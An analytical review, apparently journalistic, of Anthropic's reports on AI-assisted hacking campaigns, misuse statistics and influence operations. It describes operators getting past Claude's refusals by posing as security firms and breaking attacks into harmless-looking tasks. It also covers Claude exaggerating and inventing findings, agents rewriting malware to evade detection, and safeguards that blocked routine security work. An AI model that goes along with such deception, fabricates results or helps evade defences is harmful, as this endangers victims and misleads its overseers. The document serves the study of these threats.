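People chose the targets and built the software framework that ran the attacks. The framework divided each attack into tasks, passed them to several copies of Claude and connected Claude to hacking tools. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Anthropic's Jacob Klein said building the framework was the hardest part of the system and took a lot of human effort. Once it was built, an operator could enter a target and click a button.

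Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The operators got around this by claiming to work for legitimate security firms, and the framework gave Claude small tasks that looked harmless on their own. The deception worked until the sustained activity triggered detection. Klein told VentureBeat that each query had looked legitimate and that the pattern appeared only across many queries.

Anthropic divided the campaign into six phases.

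| Phase | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
| 2. Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Whether to go further, after reading Claude's findings |
| 3. Finding a way in | Looked for weaknesses, then wrote and tested an exploit | Whether to use the exploit to break in |
| 4. Moving through the network | Collected passwords and other credentials, and worked out what they opened | Whether to use the credentials, and whether to enter the most sensitive systems |
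| 5. Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Which data to take |
| 6. Keeping records | Documented the attack throughout | Nothing, according to Anthropic |

In its shorter summary of the case, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. Klein described these moments to The Wall Street Journal as brief exchanges in which a person told Claude to continue or stop, or asked whether it was sure.

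The full report gives timings for two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a way into a network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the break-in. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and the person's part took five to twenty minutes.

Between these approvals, Claude worked out which stolen credentials gave access to which systems and judged which data a spy would want. It had also tested its exploit against the target's systems before a person approved the break-in.

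Claude's records let one operator take over from another and resume an attack after a break. Anthropic saw evidence that GTG-1002 then passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, but did not report what those teams did.

Anthropic banned accounts as it found them during a ten-day investigation in September. As many as four intrusions succeeded before it blocked the hackers, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025). The company said that none of the successful intrusions was against the US government, but would not say whether the hackers had attempted one. Some coverage did not clearly distinguish targets from victims. CyberScoop, for example, wrote that Anthropic had claimed breaches of at least 30 organisations.

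### What the 80 to 90% rests on

Anthropic did not publish a calculation for its figure for Claude's share of the work, but wrote that its analysis of "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns" confirmed it. At the peak of the campaign, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which no person could have done by hand. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which Anthropic interpreted as a sign that it was analysing stolen information rather than explaining things to a human reader.

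A rate of several requests per second is good evidence of automation, but an ordinary script can also reach it, so speed alone does not show how many decisions Claude made. Calculating a percentage would also require defining the total and choosing a unit for counting it.

Anthropic described Claude's share of the work in different ways. According to the full report, Claude did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work, and people contributed 10 to 20% of the "total effort". According to the summary, Claude performed 80 to 90% of the campaign. A campaign includes choosing targets and building the framework, which are not tactical work, so the same percentage is unlikely to be right for both the tactical work and the whole campaign.

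People's share of the work also depends on how it is measured. In Anthropic's two examples, people contributed between about 1% and 14% of the combined working time. Their share of individual actions was probably even smaller, because Claude took so many. Their share could be much larger if measured by skill or difficulty, since Klein said that building the framework was the hardest part.

Anthropic could see only what happened on Claude, so it could not directly observe how long people spent preparing the framework, checking results with other tools or exploiting the access afterwards. This work could have been substantial. The report says that the attackers had to validate all of Claude's claimed results carefully because it made mistakes, which is hard to reconcile with reviews that lasted only a few minutes.

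Anthropic has not used a consistent standard of autonomy. In August 2025, Klein described Claude as running the extortion campaign from start to finish. Three months later, Anthropic wrote that people had been "very much in the loop" in the extortion campaign, to show how much more autonomous GTG-1002 was. Both descriptions may be defensible, but readers can't use them to compare the two campaigns precisely.

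The figure is best understood as the investigators' estimate of how much of the hands-on work went ahead without a person directing it. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, found even that hard to accept, because linking the phases of an attack without human checks remained difficult. She described the incident as "a hybrid model" in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*. Klein described it similarly. He told CyberScoop that the work would have taken a team of about ten people without AI, but that it still needed a human operator and was "not fully automatic or fully agentic".

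Most of the experts Live Science consulted thought the danger did not depend on whether Claude did 50% or 90% of the work. That is reasonable, since either share would let a small group attack more organisations. The percentage matters more for judging Anthropic's report, because its claim that the campaign was a historic first depends on how little of the work people did.

### Claude's mistakes and Anthropic's correction

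Claude often exaggerated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude sometimes claimed to have entered an internal system when it had not. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The admission is more believable because it weakens the company's main claim. But Anthropic didn't say how often Claude was wrong. The operators could have relied on Claude for most purposes if it invented one result in fifty, but at one in three they would have had to repeat much of the work and would have saved far less labour.

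Anthropic's investigators also used Claude extensively to analyse the large amount of data from the case, and the company presented this as an example of AI helping defenders. Anthropic did not explain how the investigators checked Claude's analysis, even though they had just found that the same family of models invented evidence.

Anthropic originally wrote in its summary that the attack peaked at "thousands of requests per second". On 14 November, the day after publication, the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often multiple per second. If "multiple" means fewer than ten, the original figure was at least a hundred times too high.

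The company noted the correction at the bottom of the page. The full report had given the lower rate, so the mistake does not undermine its analysis. But Anthropic gave speed as one of its main reasons for believing that Claude had worked autonomously, and the first readers of the summary saw a figure that greatly overstated the speed.

### Doubts about the proof

Much of the criticism concerned what Anthropic left out of the report. Toby Murray, a computer security researcher at the University of Melbourne, pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that the report contains no indicators of compromise, so an organisation can't tell from it whether it was also a victim. He contrasted the report with a recent publication on Chinese state espionage by the US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners, which included detailed indicators.

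Anthropic did not answer BleepingComputer's request for technical information. Klein later told CyberScoop that the company had given indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but had not wanted to give them to the general public.

Private sharing can protect many likely targets without showing the attackers exactly what investigators know about them. But it doesn't help organisations outside those arrangements, and it gives the public no way to check Anthropic's account. There was also less reason for secrecy by November, because GTG-1002 had lost its accounts weeks earlier and must have known that Anthropic had found it.

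Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but wanted more detail, saying that defenders still did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated, where Claude had invented results or how often people had intervened. Publishing examples of Claude's failures would have answered some of these questions without identifying a victim. It would also have shown whether Claude had solved difficult problems or mostly run standard tools.

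The report also gives no evidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored, and Anthropic did not explain why it had "high confidence" in that attribution. Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said he was not familiar with the report and objected to "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). The Chinese embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that tracing cyberattacks was complex and accused the United States of using the subject to smear China.

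China would probably deny a real operation as firmly as a false accusation, so these denials don't help much in deciding who was responsible. The complaint about evidence is still fair, though Klein answered part of it in his interview with CyberScoop. He said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein added he could not reveal everything that pointed to China.

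The overlap in infrastructure may be the strongest of these clues, but outsiders can't assess it without knowing which servers or earlier groups he meant. Working hours are much weaker evidence, because several countries share China's time zone and a careful group could imitate a schedule. The clues are more persuasive together, and they make a Chinese connection plausible, but nobody outside Anthropic can use them to check whether "high confidence" was justified.

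Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a major American model, since they could use private models and Anthropic was likely to notice them. She suggested that they may have wanted publicity, to show the US government that they could carry out the kind of attack it feared.

That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the work and the hackers accepted the risk. Other suspected state groups have made the same choice, including the one that attacked Vietnamese organisations. A group that wanted to be noticed would also have had little need to pose as a security firm, except perhaps to get past Claude's refusals.

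### Doubts about what the AI added

Other critics accepted that an attack had probably taken place but doubted that AI had made much difference. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) asked how useful the automation was when so few attacks succeeded, and whether the hackers would have done better with traditional methods. If four of 30 attempts succeeded, the success rate was about 13%.

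The success rate cannot be compared with that of a similar group working without AI, because there is no record of one attacking the same targets. The count of successes is also incomplete, because Anthropic interrupted the campaign and included only intrusions it could validate. Spies may be satisfied with a low success rate if one of the victims is a government agency, and a group can tolerate more failures if each attempt needs much less labour. The rate is therefore weak evidence against Anthropic's claim, though it suggests that Claude was far from an expert hacker.

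Kevin Beaumont objected that the attackers "aren't inventing something new". They used well-known tools that security products could already detect, and Anthropic agreed that the campaign relied overwhelmingly on such tools. Many researchers compared AI's role to that of older hacking software such as Metasploit, which has helped people run known attacks for decades without greatly increasing the harm they do.

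Anthropic says the novelty lay in how Claude linked the tools. In its account, Claude interpreted the results and chose what to try next, whereas a traditional tool carries out the attack that a person selects. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, agreed. He told Live Science that the attacks themselves were "trivial and not scary", but he was worried by how far the AI had organised them.

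Anthropic later put numbers on this argument in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a study of 832 banned accounts. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, the highest of any actor they had observed. Yet the group had used only 30 techniques from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, about as many as dozens of actors with medium scores. They concluded that GTG-1002 was exceptional because its framework allowed Claude to carry out a sequence of steps by itself.

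This supports Beaumont's description of the techniques but contradicts his conclusion. Anthropic designed the score and applied it to its own evidence, so the result is not independent support for the company. The score also includes how much the AI model contributed, so a case that Anthropic already considered highly autonomous would naturally score high. Mitrokotsa thought that existing frameworks and scripts could have achieved similar efficiencies, and Anthropic has not published a comparison that shows otherwise.

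Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get AI models to do things nobody else could. He asked why the models gave these hackers what they wanted 90% of the time, while everyone else had to deal with "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips", meaning flattery, refusals and invented answers.

The question is partly based on a misreading of the figure. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, not that it succeeded or obeyed 90% of the time. Anthropic also reported that the hackers had to deal with answers Claude had invented. They reduced refusals by deceiving Claude, and they had a specially built framework that most users lack.

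Other people had already achieved comparable results with similar preparation. In the Carnegie Mellon tests, Claude had succeeded once it had purpose-built tools. CyberScoop reported that researchers at New York University had automated large parts of a ransomware attack earlier in 2025, using a publicly available version of ChatGPT. These examples show that GTG-1002 would not have needed knowledge that nobody else had, though they do not prove that Claude performed as well against real organisations.

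Tentler had a better point about reliability. Claude Opus 4 had lost track of long plans in Pattern Labs' tests, but Anthropic said that GTG-1002's attacks continued across several days without people having to reconstruct what had happened. The framework may explain the difference, since it kept track of progress and Claude wrote everything down. But Anthropic did not say which Claude model the group had used, so other researchers could not try to reproduce the result under similar conditions.

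Murray's view was between the two camps. He thought that many tasks in a break-in were similar enough to programming for Claude Code to do them, so the basic account did not especially surprise him. He was more doubtful that the hackers had made Claude much more reliable than usual, and suggested that its false reports might explain the low success rate. He argued that, whatever had happened in this case, defenders would be foolish to assume that AI hacking would stay at its current level.

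Seun Ajao, who lectures in data science and AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, also considered the account plausible but probably overstated. He thought Claude's invented findings and the small number of successful break-ins made it more credible, because a company making up a story to advertise its model would have had little reason to include either. That argument makes fabrication unlikely, but Anthropic could still have exaggerated a real event.

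heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* pointed out that software already existed that let AI agents operate more than 150 security tools, though it still needed close human involvement and expertise. This fits the version of events that Klein gave in interviews better than the idea of an attack that ran itself.

### What later evidence changed

As of early December 2026, no victim appears to have identified itself publicly, and no government appears to have published its own evidence about the campaign. Anthropic said it notified the authorities and affected organisations where appropriate, and some of them may have confirmed the findings privately.

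The most prominent official response came from the US Congress. On 26 November 2025, Republican leaders of the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask for testimony at a hearing in December. They accepted that the hackers were Chinese and state-sponsored, but based this on Anthropic's disclosures and press reports. Their announcement, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), called the operation "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which is more cautious than Anthropic's description and fits the published evidence better.

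Several public catalogues now include the campaign, which can make it look better confirmed than it is. MITRE ATT&CK's entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, lists more than 20 techniques and describes the group as "a likely China nexus espionage actor". Almost every technique cites Anthropic's report. MITRE uses such entries to organise reported activity in a common vocabulary, which helps defenders compare cases. An entry does not mean that MITRE investigated the campaign.

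Other catalogues, including Malpedia, depend on the same source. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1263* collects more than 30 news reports about the campaign, but these are based on Anthropic's announcement and so amount to only one source of evidence. The entry qualifies its central claims with "reportedly" or "allegedly".

Other companies have observed similar activity, which makes the general pattern more credible. In the summer of 2025, the security firm Volexity saw China-backed hackers use AI models to choose targets, write deceptive emails and create malicious software. Steven Adair, its president, said that AI was helping them do more and work faster. Shortly before Anthropic's announcement, Google reported that hackers linked to the Russian government had used an AI model to generate instructions for malware during attacks on Ukraine. However, neither case involved an AI running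 most of a break-in.

A closer parallel came in September 2026, when Anthropic described a suspected Russian state group that had automated much of its espionage with Claude. This time the company published indicators of compromise. It also pointed to a separate Microsoft report on some of the same methods, which gave readers evidence from a company with a different view of the activity. Martin reported that security experts had largely applauded the September publication. The publication shows that Anthropic can release technical evidence about an espionage case, which makes it seem more likely that the company chose to omit such evidence in November 2025 than that it had to.

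In the same report, Anthropic said that GTG-1002's way of working had since spread to every class of hacker it investigated. If so, the company was right about how hacking would change. But Anthropic had improved its systems to look for similar behaviour, so its investigators would tend to find it, and later cases cannot show how much Claude did in the GTG-1002 campaign.

Tests provide stronger evidence about what the models can do. In 2026, Claude models took over a whole simulated company network and broke into real organisations during tests, without a person approving each stage. Critics can therefore no longer reasonably dismiss the 2025 report by arguing that AI models can't link the steps of a break-in. However, these models were newer than the version available to GTG-1002, so the tests do not establish what that version could do.

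Anthropic later added some claims about the campaign without adding proof. In a later study, Guru and colleagues wrote that the group had compromised "government and critical infrastructure targets" in several countries. The original report had listed government agencies and major technology companies among the victims but had not mentioned critical infrastructure. Guru and colleagues did not say what kind of infrastructure was compromised or how Anthropic knew.

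In September 2026, Anthropic called the operation a "suspected state-sponsored campaign", which sounds less certain than the "high confidence" it expressed in 2025. The company did not announce a revised attribution, and the wording may not reflect a change of mind, because Anthropic also used "suspected" for other state groups in the same report.

Any organisation that received the indicators in 2025 could still confirm that the campaign took place, and perhaps who was behind it, if it had found the same servers or intrusions in its own records. An outside investigator would also need Anthropic's logs to establish how much of the work Claude did.

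## Banned hacking accounts and the cyber cases of 2026

GTG-1002 was an extreme case. The June 2026 study of 832 banned accounts better shows what ordinary offenders did. Most used Claude to prepare attacks, mainly by writing malware. The September 2026 misuse report described several hackers who had gone much further and let Claude run large parts of their break-ins.

### How the study worked

Guru and colleagues chose the accounts from a larger group banned between March 2025 and March 2026 because they knew enough about what each user had done. They summarised each account's activity, identified the techniques used and matched them to entries in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

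Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that 560 accounts (67.3%) used AI to write malware. Far fewer used AI once they were inside a victim's network.

| Use of AI | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a victim's computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening or disabling security software | About 55% |
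| Moving from one machine to others in a network | 6.5% |

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points depended on the user, including how clear their intent was, how skilled they seemed and how they tried to avoid detection. Up to 35 more depended on how much the model could help with the harm and which Claude product the user had. The last 30 were for actual or possible consequences. Claude graded the users' technical skill, based on their prompts and the tools they used.

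Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so if any of them is zero, the risk is zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead, so that someone who had written working malware, for example, would get a high score even if there was no sign yet of a victim. The disadvantage is that the score measures how worrying a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), accounting for about 8% of the variation, and the number of techniques was an equally poor predictor. The stage of an attack at which the user turned to AI mattered more. The 54 accounts that used it to move through a network scored an average of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

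Guru and colleagues concluded that orchestration, not technical skill, now separates high-risk hackers from low-risk ones. They used "orchestration" to mean building a framework, like GTG-1002's, that lets a model link the stages of an attack by itself. This conclusion goes further than their statistics because, as they point out, ATT&CK has no entry for orchestration, so they could not count it across the accounts. Their main evidence is GTG-1002, and elsewhere in the study they present the idea as a prediction.

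The figures support only the conclusion that the accounts Anthropic found most worrying were more likely to use AI inside victims' networks. They do not show that skill has stopped mattering. The score does not measure success, so two hackers could have the same score even if the more skilled one succeeds far more often.

### What a sample of banned accounts can't show

The study includes only people whom Anthropic caught, so it can't show how many others misused Claude or how they differed from those it caught. Choosing well-documented accounts probably also favoured people who used Claude heavily. The study counts each account as a separate "actor", although one person may hold several.

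These limits make the rise from 33% to 56% hard to interpret. Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to it. They also wrote that the number of hackers using AI is growing. That is likely, but a sample chosen for its level of detail can't establish it. What people did with Claude changed little. Use of AI to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and phishing fell by 8.6%, while the typical number of techniques stayed at 16.

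*Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a commentary on the study by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the most capable attackers may avoid Claude and use open models or other providers, and that the data therefore probably understates what they are doing. That is a reasonable guess, although GTG-1002 shows that some well-resourced groups accepted the risk of being seen.

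The findings seem less dramatic in an outside analysis of almost the same data. Anthropic supplied 11 months of data on 793 of these users for the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study by the American telecoms company Verizon. Verizon reported that fewer than 1% of them had a high or critical risk rating, so the increase that Guru and colleagues found was mostly a move from low to medium risk.

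Verizon also checked how unusual the techniques were by counting the known hacking programs that already used each one. The median was 55 programs, and less than 2.5% of the techniques were used by one program or none. Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers do familiar things faster and on a larger scale.

Verizon could also compare Anthropic's data with real breaches, which Anthropic could not do alone. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for breaking into systems, yet its share of actual break-ins had barely changed in several years. Perhaps AI made the messages easier to write without making them much more successful against organisations. But the comparison is weak evidence about 2026, because Verizon's breach data stops at the end of October 2025. Verizon warned that its assessment of AI might be out of date by the time it was published.

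### A Russian espionage group

The most extensive cyber case in the September report involves GTG-20006, which spied on Ukraine and its supporters. Anthropic found more than 20 organisations in the group's plans and operations, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies, think tanks and defence companies. The group copied email from at least eight organisations and was particularly interested in drones. It stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built and learned details of an unannounced product.

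Some of the thefts had no obvious connection to Ukraine. The group took more than 300,000 national identity records, and registry data on more than half a million companies, from a North African government technology authority.

The group used AI at every stage. Claude researched targets, helped build the phishing system, ran commands on victims' machines and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. The group also had AI agents watch for signs that security products had recognised its malware. When the agents found such signs, they rewrote the malware until the products no longer detected it.

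Anthropic argued that this reverses an old advantage for defenders. A new detection rule used to slow attackers down, but now they may be able to get around it faster than defenders can write the next one. Anthropic added "at least in theory", and that caution is justified because the company did not publish how long each rewrite took or how long the new versions went undetected.

People still chose each target and directed the break-ins, but otherwise they mostly stepped in to improve the automated workflows. Scheduled jobs renewed the group's stolen access and collected files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement.

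Anthropic wrote that its evidence was consistent with public reporting linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the American and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR. It did not state how confident it was in the link. One operator spoke Russian, and the targets suited Russian interests. The Russian embassy in Washington did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

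This attribution has better outside support than most of Anthropic's others. On 31 July 2026, six weeks before the September report, Microsoft (2026) described one of the group's methods. The hackers tampered with guest Wi-Fi at hotels and similar venues so that they could send travellers who connected to fake sign-in pages or offer them malware disguised as updates. Microsoft attributed this to a sub-group of Midnight Blizzard because of distinctive technical similarities and a similar choice of victims. It also reported that AI supported "a significant portion" of the operations.

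*Hackers Hijack Hotel Wi-Fi to Steal Microsoft 365 Credentials* (Paganini, 2026) reports that another security firm, ReliaQuest, had documented the hotel attacks before Microsoft said who was behind them, so there is little doubt that the attacks took place. The evidence about AI is less independent, because Anthropic and OpenAI helped Microsoft with its investigation. Microsoft did find its own evidence in one piece of malware, whose detailed and consistent comments suggested that an AI model might have helped write it. Microsoft's account does not cover the drone thefts or the break-in in North Africa, for which Anthropic remains the main source.

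### Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters

GTG-50014 is Anthropic's label for several clusters of criminals who stole data to sell it or extort its owners. Most of their intrusions began with stolen passwords or access keys. One French-speaking operator automatically downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for keys that developers had left inside by mistake.

Anthropic reported that the criminals then took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and put it on a public website to press the company to pay. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also broke into companies that provide software to other businesses, since one such break-in can expose many customers. One of these break-ins gave them data from about 200 organisations, and another gave them data from thousands.

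Speed is the clearest sign of what Claude contributed. In one case, the criminals went from a single stolen key to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they collected more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. These tokens let someone into an account without a password. Anthropic wrote that AI agents did "nearly all of the work".

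The attackers set broad goals, such as finding valuable data, and often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from. Claude examined each system, wrote the programs it needed and kept trying until it had finished. The attackers then decided how to make money from the results. One claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to companies they were also extorting, but Anthropic did not confirm the payments.

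The link to ShinyHunters is fairly weak. Anthropic called the operators "suspected" affiliates and acknowledged that they appeared to be separate, with their own tools and ways of working, but concluded from their methods and aims that they belonged to the same overall operation. Many criminals steal passwords, copy databases and demand money, so these similarities alone would not distinguish one gang from another. Anthropic did not publish any more specific evidence of a connection.

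### The group in Changsha

GTG-10007 was a team of Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, Hunan province. Anthropic described their work as espionage. They targeted about 50 organisations, including government agencies in several regions, and also ran a research programme to find unknown flaws in security products.

Claude worked on this research around the clock. It studied the products' software, suggested where flaws might be, wrote code to exploit them and tested that code on copies of the products in the group's own laboratory. One workflow produced more than a dozen possible new vulnerabilities in a month. That count came from an automated process, and some of the findings may turn out to be wrong. The group confirmed several flaws in one major security product, but Anthropic did not report that the manufacturer had confirmed them. By contrast, Mozilla checked the flaws that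 Claude found in Firefox.

Thirteen other agents ran on a schedule and gathered public material, such as American military documents and contract notices, for intelligence-style summaries. The human operators built and adjusted these systems, read the results and took part in the break-ins. They stole student data from an education technology company and reached the internal systems of a retailer. They also obtained names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

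Anthropic knew that two of the people involved were undergraduates studying computing and communications at a university in Hunan. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking.

It is much less clear whom they worked for. Anthropic wrote that the material they gathered matched the priorities of state intelligence, but did not claim that the state had hired or directed them. It also reported that all their hands-on hacking targeted victims in China, which would be odd for a foreign espionage team and is hard to reconcile with the theft in Southeast Asia. The group might have been contractors, students building a reputation, or both.

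CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* described "two Chinese undergraduates who ran" the vulnerability research, which made the case sound simpler and more surprising. Anthropic said only that two of the operators were undergraduates, and did not say who was in charge.

### A lone hacktivist

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist whom Anthropic labels GTG-50029 attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The hacktivist seems to have wanted to expose people connected with a particular political movement. Anthropic did not name the movement or explain the hacktivist's reasons.

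The hacktivist tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14 of them. The stolen data included records of party members and donors, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some of them from minors. One break-in yielded about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions.

Claude helped the hacktivist write and debug an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a widely used program for running websites. The attack worked against at least four sites. Teams of AI agents also explored targets, reviewed code and checked one another's findings.

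The most harmful product may have been a search engine that combined the data the hacktivist had stolen with tens of millions of records from older breaches, including national health identifiers. The hacktivist put it on the dark web, where anyone could search by name for people linked to the movement.

A person chose the cause, the targets and what to publish, but Anthropic placed this case among those in which agents ran for hours or days with minimal supervision. It described the hacktivist as a single individual and did not suggest a government connection, though it gave no level of confidence for either judgement. Its investigators could see how the work was organised, which is reasonable evidence that one person directed it, but they could not rule out a sponsor who never appeared in the conversations.

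### Stolen keys to AI services

For a month, the hacktivist ran the entire campaign on other people's Claude accounts. Businesses that build Claude into their software connect to it with an API key, a secret code that identifies the customer and determines who pays. Developers sometimes accidentally leave these keys in public code or apps, and criminals search for them.

Anthropic explained that criminals can sell a stolen key or use it to run attacks at the owner's expense. Using it also hides them, because their activity appears to come from a legitimate customer. Some of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

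Anthropic usually responds to criminal misuse by closing the account. This is harder when the criminal is using a stolen key, because the account belongs to a customer who has done nothing wrong and may depend on the service. Identity checks don't solve the problem either, because the person Anthropic checked is not the person using the key.

A Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, made AI companies its main target. It first tricked one company's automated testing system into revealing keys for several AI services. It then used similar methods against about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. The group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and tried more than a dozen routes, all of which failed.

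Another criminal group, GTG-50021, sold what it advertised as cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. Its software also stole the customers' Anthropic login details, which the group sold to other resellers.

Anthropic stressed that the keys came from its customers and that these attackers had not broken into its own systems. The distinction is fair, but Anthropic's most restricted models are still at risk. Some groups tried to reach such models through outside evaluators and members of trusted-access programmes, so the restrictions also depend on how well those organisations protect their access.

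### Whether sophistication still identifies an attacker

Anthropic concluded from these cases that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation." Investigators have often taken a complex, well-organised attack as a sign that a government was responsible, since few others could afford the staff. In Anthropic's view, a lone activist or a small gang can now do as much work.

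Anthropic also wrote that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. This is compatible with the WordPress flaw and the vulnerabilities found in Changsha if "technique" means a general method of attack, because a hacker can use a familiar method on a flaw that nobody has reported. Verizon's finding that rare techniques were uncommon is consistent with Anthropic's statement.

The main change is therefore that attacks need less labour. Many custom tools or simultaneous victims no longer prove that a large team was at work. Anthropic said these campaigns would have required many skilled operators "even just a year ago". That exaggerates how recent the change is, since its own August 2025 report described one criminal who used Claude against 17 organisations in a month.

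The evidence that unskilled people can now do this work is weaker. The student in Changsha was already applying for hacking jobs, and Anthropic did not say how capable the hacktivist was before using Claude. In the June study, Anthropic reported that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This suggests that AI gives beginners access to a wide range of methods, but not that they use them as well as skilled users do.

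Attribution is still possible. Microsoft linked the hotel attacks to Midnight Blizzard partly through technical habits, which can identify a group even when its level of skill does not. Anthropic could also read the hackers' conversations with Claude, which victims cannot do. A political party that found its donor records had been stolen might reasonably suspect a foreign intelligence service, and would have no easy way to learn that the thief was one activist.

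Journalists mostly accepted Anthropic's argument, and some stated it more strongly. CyberScoop wrote that AI had removed the skill advantage of state-sponsored hackers. It also wrote that the Russian campaign had "hit" more than 20 organisations, though Anthropic had called them targets and confirmed thefts from fewer. In *Anthropic report*, Basu (2026) wrote for Axios that a handful of people could now mount operations that once required "legions of spies, engineers or hackers".

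David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works on security at Google, compared the change to the rise of commercial spyware. Spyware companies gave their customers abilities that only governments used to have, and he thought AI was doing the same for hacking, Martin reported. The comparison is useful because it applies even if AI only lets many more people carry out existing kinds of attack. But Martin noted that Anthropic had not published overall figures on the misuse it detects, so outsiders can't tell how large that group has become.

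Mishcon de Reya concluded that businesses should stop assuming that attackers with little skill pose little risk. The advice is sensible even if the most striking cases are rare, because a business can't choose who attacks it.

All the hackers in these cases used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on the more capable Fable and Mythos models and pointed to the extra safeguards on them. When Mishcon de Reya tested Fable, it found that the safeguards also interrupted routine security work that would not have helped an attacker.

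## Influence operations

An influence operation is an organised attempt to manipulate public debate, usually while hiding who is behind it. For example, one office might run a hundred social media accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens and all praise the same politician. Anthropic defines the term by the intent to deceive, distort or covertly influence, so it also covers staff at openly state-owned broadcasters who present unverified claims as fact.

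Anthropic's first misuse report described one influence operation, and its September 2026 report described nine. In the later report, Anthropic rated the operations' reach on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far content spreads beyond the accounts that first post it. The scale comes from the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation.

In Category One, the content stays within one community on one platform. An operator in Kenya, for example, had Claude write political posts in batches of 50, which circulated only among fake accounts and local influencers. Category Two includes content that appears on several platforms but doesn't spread beyond one community, such as the articles on a French advertising agency's false news sites. In Category Three, the content spreads on several platforms and among several groups. Anthropic put an Iranian operation there because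 sympathetic channels had passed its material on. In Category Four, the content reaches the mainstream media. For example, a radio station in the Central African Republic broadcast one operation's content. The top two categories are for content that celebrities amplify or that leads to a political response or violence. Anthropic placed none of the nine operations in either.

### The commercial network of 2025

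The operation in the first report sold political support to clients in several countries, all outside the United States. Anthropic found that the operation ran more than 100 accounts on Facebook and X. The operator gave each account a persona with its own political views, and Claude kept those views consistent across both platforms.

Claude also decided how the accounts behaved. When a real user posted something, Claude chose whether the account should like, share, comment on or ignore the post, based on the persona's politics and the client's aims. It wrote the comments in the appropriate language. It also wrote instructions for image generators and judged the results. Anthropic considered Claude's decision-making the most novel part of the case, because it let one operator manage many accounts that reacted to events as people do.

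According to Anthropic, the network "engaged with" tens of thousands of real accounts. This may mean only that the fake accounts liked or commented on those accounts' posts, so it doesn't show that tens of thousands of people responded. No post went viral, and the operator seemed to prefer a steady presence. The operator mostly promoted moderate opinions.

Likes and shares can understate the audience of such a network. *Digital yard signs* (2024), a study by Clemson University researchers, examined 686 accounts that had made more than 130,000 posts about American politics. The posts got few likes or reposts, but they were all replies in real users' conversations, where people who did not follow the accounts could see them.

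### The nine operations of 2026

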